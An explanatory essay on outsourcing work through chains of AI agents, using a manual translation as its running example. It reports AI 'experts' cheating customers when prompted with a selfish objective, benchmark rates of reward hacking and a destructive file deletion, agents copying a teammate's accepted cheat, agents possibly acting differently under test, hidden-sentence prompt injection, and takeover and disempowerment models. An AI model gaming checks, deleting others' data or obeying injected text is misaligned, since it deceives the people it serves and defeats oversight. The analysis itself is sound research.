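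Other markets ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. Erlei and Meub left liability out of these markets because it had already solved the problem. In half of them they added *reputation*, so customers could recognise experts they had used before but could not see other customers' experiences. Prices fell and most customers bought. The table shows how often customers with a big problem got the cheap treatment. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same design.

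| Experts | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation and verifiability made people more honest but hardly affected the AI experts, whose conduct depended almost entirely on their objective. The fair experts instead over-treated 25% to 39% of small problems. Experts maximising the combined payoff lost money unless treatments were verifiable. The AI markets were also more concentrated, with each active expert serving about three customers per round, compared with 1.5 among people. Customers of experts with a selfish objective or none paid 2.7 to 4.7 on average, while people paid 5.2 to 5.8.

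Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability made some AI markets less efficient, but this result is doubtful. With experts that had no objective, the market's share of the possible gains fell from 47% to 9%, whereas among people it rose from 13% to 34%. The reported prices and profits imply that these AI experts solved about 63% of problems with no rule and 40% with verifiability, although they gave almost everyone the cheap treatment in both cases. Since that treatment solves only small problems, the two groups of customers must have had different mixes of problems. The same flaw affects the finding that reputation sharply reduced the gains of selfish experts' customers, but not the table, which covers only big problems.

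The experiment used one model, which the researchers told to act as a participant in an experiment, and customers couldn't pay for a check. The result is still a warning for the manufacturer, because one sentence in the prompt determined whether experts nearly always cheated or almost never did, and the owner of a hired agent writes that sentence. Liability looks like the best remedy, but the simulation enforced it perfectly, whereas a translation company with $10,000 can't pay for $80,000 of damage.

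### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent can also cheat without its owner intending it, through *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This freed the storage, so a simple check would have passed.

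Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for instance, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates don't predict how often a translation agent would skip a review, but they show that "completed" can mean very different things depending on the model. The manufacturer may not know which model the owner uses.

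In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflates success rates. On 23 cybersecurity tasks, 22 models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions. A strict prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Forbidding shortcuts in the brief is therefore worthwhile, but the work still needs to be checked.

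What an agent knows about the check also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The manufacturer's contract has to state the standard for acceptance, but it needn't reveal which pages the engineer will read.

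In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and instead builds shortcuts into tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The manufacturer could adapt this by adding a reference to a nonexistent figure to the bid and requiring the reviewer to list any inconsistencies. If the list doesn't mention the figure, probably nobody read that page carefully. The planted error should be harmless, and the first agent must remove it before the bid goes out.

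### When a check pays for itself

Suppose checking the translation costs $150, a hidden fault would cost the manufacturer $2,000, and the check catches 80% of faults. If a share p of translations has such a fault, the check saves 0.8 × p × $2,000 on average, or $1,600 × p. This exceeds the $150 cost when p is above 150/1,600, or about 9.4%.

This assumes that the translation company corrects faults for free and in time. If each correction costs the manufacturer $400, catching a fault saves only $1,600, and the threshold rises to about 11.7%. If corrections are free, the threshold falls to about 0.23% for a fault that would cause $80,000 of damage, like the swapped pressure terms. The engineer should therefore read the safety chapter even if the translation company is very reliable.

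Work that passes a check can still be faulty. If 10% of translations are faulty, and the check catches 80% of those and never rejects a good one, about 2.2% of the translations that pass still contain a fault.

### Withholding the payment

The calculation so far assumes a fixed fault rate, but the manufacturer can lower it by paying only after the check. Under ERC-8183, an evaluator decides whether escrowed money goes to the provider. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) uses the same arrangement and has the evaluator compare the provider's evidence with the agreed criteria. On the Agent Commerce Protocol, Xiong and colleagues found that the provider receives the budget minus fees for the platform and the evaluator.

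Suppose the translation agent's owner would save $400 by skipping the engineer's review but lose the whole $1,300 if the manufacturer found out. A check that catches 80% of such cases would cost a cheating owner $1,040 on average. Checking a random 39% of jobs therefore makes cheating unprofitable, at an average cost of about $58 per job instead of the $150 per job for checking them all. This works only if the owner believes the checks will happen, and a marketplace can ensure that more easily than a customer with a single manual.

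Some systems automate the evaluator's decision. *TessPay* (2026) would release payment only with cryptographic evidence that the agent carried out the task. *TessIndex* (2026) records a receipt for every tool or model call and has several independent verifiers confirm it. Such receipts could expose an owner who charges for model runs that never took place, but they would be much less useful for judging the quality of the German.

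Many translation faults appear only weeks later, but few providers would wait that long for the whole fee. The manufacturer could pay $1,000 after the engineer's check and the other $300 a month later. The provider would then lose only $300 if a fault appeared during that month, so the manufacturer would still have to rely mainly on the engineer's check.

### Settling a dispute

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the provider also put down a deposit before starting. The work counts as accepted unless the client objects within a fixed period and puts down a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Under this scheme, a fault that appears after the period ends affects only the provider's reputation score, so the manufacturer would still need its contractual claim for damages.

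*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and any cancellation period in advance. For the manual, the cancellation period should be long enough for an engineer to read the text, and the arbitration panel needs someone who knows technical German. The panel's members would also see the manual, so they must accept the same confidentiality terms. The paper adds that these remedies work only at human speed. A panel might refund the $1,300 within a week, but the tender would be over by then.

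Withholding payment also can't help if the first agent ordered the wrong thing. *RAILS* gives the example of a travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. If the first agent orders a text for maintenance staff when specialist engineers will read it, the translation company is entitled to its fee for delivering what the contract requires.

### When to return the decision to a person

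If a failed step is reversible, Tomašev and colleagues would let the first agent repeat it or hire someone else. If the step is irreversible and important, they say the agent should stop or ask a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly calls for the principal's explicit approval before an irreversible or high-value commitment. The first agent can request a corrected glossary on Wednesday by itself, but an employee should decide on Friday whether the manual goes into the bid.

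Longer chains need another stopping point. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human principal. If the translation agent tries to add a second subcontractor, either its owner guarantees that company's work or the request goes back to the manufacturer for approval.

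People who are asked for approval too often start approving requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against involving a person who has no real control and is there mainly to take the blame. An employee who doesn't read German is in that position if asked only whether to approve the translation.

Suppose the engineer finds at two o'clock that the safety chapter has several mistakes, and the translation company can't correct them before evening. The first agent should give the employee the engineer's findings and the realistic options, such as paying a human translator for an urgent correction, asking the buyer for more time, or not bidding. Asking for more time would show the buyer that the manual isn't ready, and the first agent can't judge how much that matters to the customer relationship.

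## How far this is ordinary business outsourcing

Twenty years ago, the manufacturer could have had its manual translated by an agency, which would have sent the text to a freelancer the manufacturer never met. The agency would have wanted to keep as much of the fee as it could, the freelancer might have worked for other pump makers too, and nobody at the manufacturer could have judged the German. If a chain of AI agents is only a faster version of this, the manufacturer can keep its usual habits of signing a confidentiality agreement, asking for references, checking a sample, and going back to suppliers that did well.

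There is a good case that delegation between AI agents with different owners can be handled like ordinary outsourcing. Suppliers have always had loyalties of their own, and a customer can sue the company that promised the work. The prospect of repeat business also gives suppliers a reason to do the work properly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes *relational contracts*, informal understandings that no court would enforce but that both sides keep because they value the future relationship. An agency that earns $300 on each manual and expects ten more orders won't risk $3,000 of profit to save $400 on one review, at least if the customer would find out. Long before modern regulators existed, merchants kept records of past behaviour and formed exclusive clubs, which allowed strangers with different loyalties to trade.

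### Why firms buy some work and do the rest themselves

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises his answer as being that using a market has its own costs, now called *transaction costs*. A firm takes on another task as long as organising it internally costs less than buying it, and stops growing when the two costs are equal.

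Oliver Williamson later studied which purchases are the most expensive to arrange. Among them are those that make the buyer and seller depend on each other. Suppose the translation company spends a week learning the manufacturer's pump vocabulary. The manufacturer would have to pay for that week again if it switched companies, so the translation company can charge more next time. Williamson expected firms to keep work in-house when it needs such specialised investment, recurs often, and is hard to specify in advance.

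*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists the activities behind transaction costs as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents could do all of these very cheaply, which would change what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. Suppose translating the manual in-house costs $1,600. A translation company charges $1,300, but the manufacturer's staff spend $350 worth of time finding it and agreeing on terms, and an engineer's check costs $150. Buying then costs $1,800, so the manufacturer does the work itself. If an agent cuts the $350 to $20, buying costs $1,470 and the manufacturer hires the translation company.

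However, cheaper coordination can also make firms larger. Hadfield and Koh point out that many of the limits on a firm's size come from people, who can't pass on everything they know and would often rather not work. Agents inside a firm can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any reason to shirk. If the manufacturer's own agents cut the in-house cost to $1,200, the manufacturer won't outsource the job. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which such falling costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones.

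The manufacturer can therefore use the theory to decide which costs to compare, but the theory doesn't predict that chains of hired agents will replace firms. Most of the remaining cost is the engineer's check, which was 30% of the transaction costs before the agent took over the search and 88% afterwards. Cheaper bargaining gives firms a reason to buy more work from outside, but it doesn't make that work much easier to judge.

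### What buyers know about their suppliers' suppliers

The reassuring view of outsourcing is most accurate for a buyer's direct suppliers. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were made there said they had never placed orders with any of its factories. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, measured how common such hidden subcontracting was. Its data came from a middleman that places orders for clothing brands and keeps a list of factories that have passed a building inspection. Of 32,477 orders delivered between October 2013 and May 2014, suppliers passed 36.4% to factories that weren't on the list, without telling the buyer.

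Some factories never passed orders on to unlisted factories, some passed on every order, and the rest did so occasionally. A factory was 87% more likely to pass on an order if it had passed on the previous one, and 9% more likely when the price was 25% below its usual level. The price effect should concern anyone whose agent bargains hard. Orders for well-known brands were 22% less likely to be passed on.

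The suppliers barely hid any of this, and the brands could have learned a good deal by asking. When the middleman's inspectors came to check the goods, the supplier told them where the order was, but the middleman started recording the answers only after Rana Plaza. Using those records, a simple model correctly classified whether suppliers had followed the rules for more than 82% of orders it hadn't seen before. Guessing that they always had would have been right about 64% of the time. The data come from one middleman and mostly concern cheap clothes for lesser-known brands, so rule-breaking may be much less common elsewhere.

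Companies in other industries don't seem to know much more. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* surveyed 100 companies and found that 95% had some view of the risks at their direct suppliers, but only 42% could see risks at the second tier or beyond. Although 58% had mapped their second-tier suppliers, fewer than half of those companies were in regular contact with them, partly because the direct suppliers were reluctant to put them in touch. McKinsey's *Decoding disruption to reshape manufacturing footprints* reports that awareness of risks beyond the first tier fell in 2023 and 2024 as memories of the pandemic faded.

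Legal pressure is of limited help. US rules require many companies to investigate whether their products contain conflict minerals, such as tin or gold whose sale may finance armed groups in central Africa. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 62% of the companies that went on to a full investigation in 2023 still couldn't determine where the minerals came from. Passing requirements down the supply chain by contract often fails too, according to *The missing link*, a study of three multinationals, nine of their direct suppliers and 22 suppliers further down.

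More audits can make things worse. In a model by Plambeck and Taylor, cited by Caro and colleagues, a supplier that can hide its subcontracting works harder to hide it when audits increase. The owner of a translation agent could do the same by leaving the terminology company out of the logs it shows to customers.

Even if hiring AI agents is ordinary outsourcing, the manufacturer should expect to know little about the terminology company unless it investigates.

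### No employee who can object

At a human translation agency, a freelancer who notices that chapter four of a pump manufacturer's text has gone to a rival can refuse to continue, or call the manufacturer. If software handles every step, no employee sees the text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about governments, whose police and soldiers can question or refuse an order.

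Like an employee, an AI agent can refuse an order, but ten copies of an agent don't offer the same protection as ten people. Suppose each of ten employees has a 5% chance of reporting that the company misuses customers' files. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly make the same decision, so the chance may stay close to 5%. The owner can also try different instructions until the agents stop objecting, which would be hard with employees.

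The nearest human case is a small firm whose staff all depend on the owner and often keep quiet. Many people handled the clothing orders without the brands finding out. The difference is one of degree as long as some people still work with the customers' files. It comes close to a difference in kind once a company processes the files without any staff, because then nobody but the owner could report the owner's misconduct.

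### Speed, shared models and cheap identities

*Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that agents can respond in milliseconds and that their operators can create them or shut them down instantly. Automated stock trading is the obvious precedent. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, about $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes, and Hadfield and Koh think trading algorithms probably made the crash worse.

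Speed matters more when someone supervises many contracts than it does for a single manual. If reading a contract takes an hour, one employee can read 20 in half a week, but 20,000 would keep ten people busy for a year. Messages that take little effort to send also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues explain that when applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Translation companies could face the same problem with requests for quotes. This is a difference of degree, since businesses already deal with large volumes by checking samples and charging fees. The internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge agents that crawl their pages.

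Many agents run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a translator gets a safety warning wrong 2% of the time. If a second, independent translator is equally reliable, both will get it wrong in only 0.04% of cases. If both run on the same model, that figure could stay near 2%. A shared model could also get the warning wrong in all of 100 manuals, where independent translators would get it wrong in about two. Faulty textbooks and software have always spread errors this way, so the difference from ordinary outsourcing is one of degree, but sharing a model removes much of the benefit of a second opinion.

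The nearest human case to the problem of cheap identities is a dishonest trader who closes one company and opens another. That takes some money and paperwork, whereas a new crypto wallet costs almost nothing. Most of the reviewers on some agent registries appear to be fake. Shahidi and colleagues describe two broad remedies. A platform can require everyone to log in, though someone it bans can open another account. Alternatively, accounts can carry proof that they belong to a unique person, but this works only if most people sign up.

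Reliable identities had to be created for people and companies too. Hadfield and Koh note that China's Qin rulers imposed legal surnames in the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. Companies today have to register before they can sue or be sued. A similar register for AI agents would remove most of the difference in identity, so this difference is one of degree and probably the easiest to fix.

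### No money of its own, and instructions anyone can write

An AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court. A limited company with no money is in nearly the same position, and customers have long known to ask who backs such a company. If a solvent firm is legally responsible for the translation agent, delegating to that agent is essentially ordinary outsourcing.

If nobody answers for an agent, Hadfield and Koh see two possible solutions. A law could require every agent that signs contracts to have a registered person or company that answers for it. But courts rarely hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or control, and owners may be unable to foresee what an agent with a very general goal will do. The law could instead make the agent itself a legal person with assets that a court can seize. *How to Count AIs* (2026) supports a version of this, in which agents take a corporate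 form called an "A-corp". Corporations were once a legal invention too, so this would extend an old idea. An agent that has neither an owner nor assets differs in kind from an ordinary supplier, but the manufacturer can refuse to hire it.

Agents that take instructions in plain language are harder to avoid, because taking such instructions is what makes them useful. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to try harder to exploit agents' decision rules as more trade passes through them. Fraudsters already exploit people this way, for instance by sending an accounts clerk a forged email from the director. But a person translating a manual would be unlikely to obey an instruction in chapter three to send the file elsewhere. A language model sometimes does, because it reads the customer's text and its owner's instructions in much the same way.

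For a single agent, this is still a difference of degree, because some clerks are gullible and some models are careful. But ordinary outsourcing has no close equivalent to many agents sharing the same weakness with no employee checking their work. A fraudster who fools one of twenty clerks has to start again with the next, and any of the others may report the fraud. A hidden sentence that fools one copy of a translation agent will probably fool most copies with the same instructions. If no employee reads the texts, hundreds of customers could lose their files before anyone notices.

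### Where agents are easier to supervise than people

Delegating to agents has some advantages over ordinary outsourcing. Software can record every message, file access and payment, while a human agency would struggle to say who read a particular document months earlier. An agent's memory of a client's confidential information can also be erased, whereas a freelancer will remember it at the next job.

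Both advantages depend on who controls the records, because an owner that can delete the manual can also delete the evidence of a leak. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which traders can tamper with their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if traders stay in the market for a long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. The manufacturer's contract should therefore require the translation company to delete the text but keep the access log, ideally with a third party that the company can't influence.

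Agents are also much easier to test than freelancers. A freelancer wouldn't translate 300 trial pages so that a customer could check for leaks, but an agent can do it in an afternoon. If none of the 300 trials produces a leak, the true leak rate is probably below 1%. Because copies of the agent share a model, the result applies to all of them. But it holds only if the owner uses the same model and instructions for the real job, and if the agent doesn't behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

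An agent's program can serve as a promise. Suppose two companies hold each other's secrets. Each earns $300 if both keep them and $100 if both sell them. If only one sells, it earns $400 and the other gets nothing. Selling pays more whatever the other company does, so both sell. Now suppose each company leaves the decision to a program that can read the other's code. Both can use a program that keeps the secret if the other program is identical and sells it otherwise. They then earn $300 each, and a company that changes its program gets at most $100, because the other program will then sell. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea, called *program equilibrium*, to Tennenholtz (2004).

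People can't open their minds for inspection like this, which gives software an advantage, though for now a mostly theoretical one. Nobody can read a large language model's intentions from its billions of parameters, and the other company would also need proof that the code it saw is the code that runs. Inspection could work sooner for short, fixed programs, such as one that releases a payment or deletes a file.

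### When institutions no longer need people

The lack of an employee who can object is a small part of a broader worry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, whose wages pay for much of what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on human work may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

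If AI systems do most of the work, that dependence weakens. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some countries that rely on oil revenue. Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. People as a whole could lose influence, perhaps permanently, even if every AI system does what its operator wants and none seeks power, so aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough.

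*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. People would still own companies and other assets after wages disappeared, so the income would go to them, and competition doesn't force anyone to let AI systems own property. Power might end up with very few people, but they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Because the process is gradual, society could also respond to problems as they appear. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

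The point about ownership is strong, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about why the money would go to AI systems instead of shareholders. But owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, so they too would depend on a state that needed people less. For the large majority who own little, the two outcomes might feel similar.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that scenarios like this one show a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. That makes a smooth decline less likely, though an upheaval could also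 end badly. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail.

### What separate owners add to the argument

The more hopeful view relies on people having AI systems that faithfully represent them. In a delegation chain, this protects the manufacturer only as far as its own agent, because the other agents serve their own owners. The result can be something nobody wanted, a pattern Kulveit and colleagues describe across a whole society. The manufacturer is much better placed than such a society, because it can sue, change suppliers or hire a human translator next time.

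Chains can also remove people whose judgement nobody thought to put in a contract. A freelancer who finds two contradictory temperature limits in the manual will often just ask which is right. If agents replace the freelancer, the agency's project manager and the terminologist, the chain loses three people who might have asked. An agent can ask too, but only if its owner wants it to spend time on such questions.

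On the other hand, separate owners can keep one another in check. Twenty competing translation companies are harder for anyone to control than one large company that does everything with its own agents. This protection shrinks if all twenty rent the same model or depend on one marketplace for customers. *How to Count AIs* suggests that voters could require AI developers to train their systems in different ways, so that the systems don't all end up with the same goals. It also suggests limiting an A-corp's size until it has a record of trustworthy behaviour.

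It also matters who starts the chain. As long as the manufacturer orders the manual and can refuse to pay for it, human demand still decides what the agents do. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply too fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, these machines take over, all production goes into making more machines, and people consume nothing.

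That is an extreme result from a simple model, and agents today commission very little work from one another. But it depends on a practical assumption, that participants in the market are indistinguishable. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that people can still design the rules of agent markets. A sensible first rule would be to require a registered person or company behind every agent that signs a contract, so that a customer or a court could ask someone what a purchase was for.
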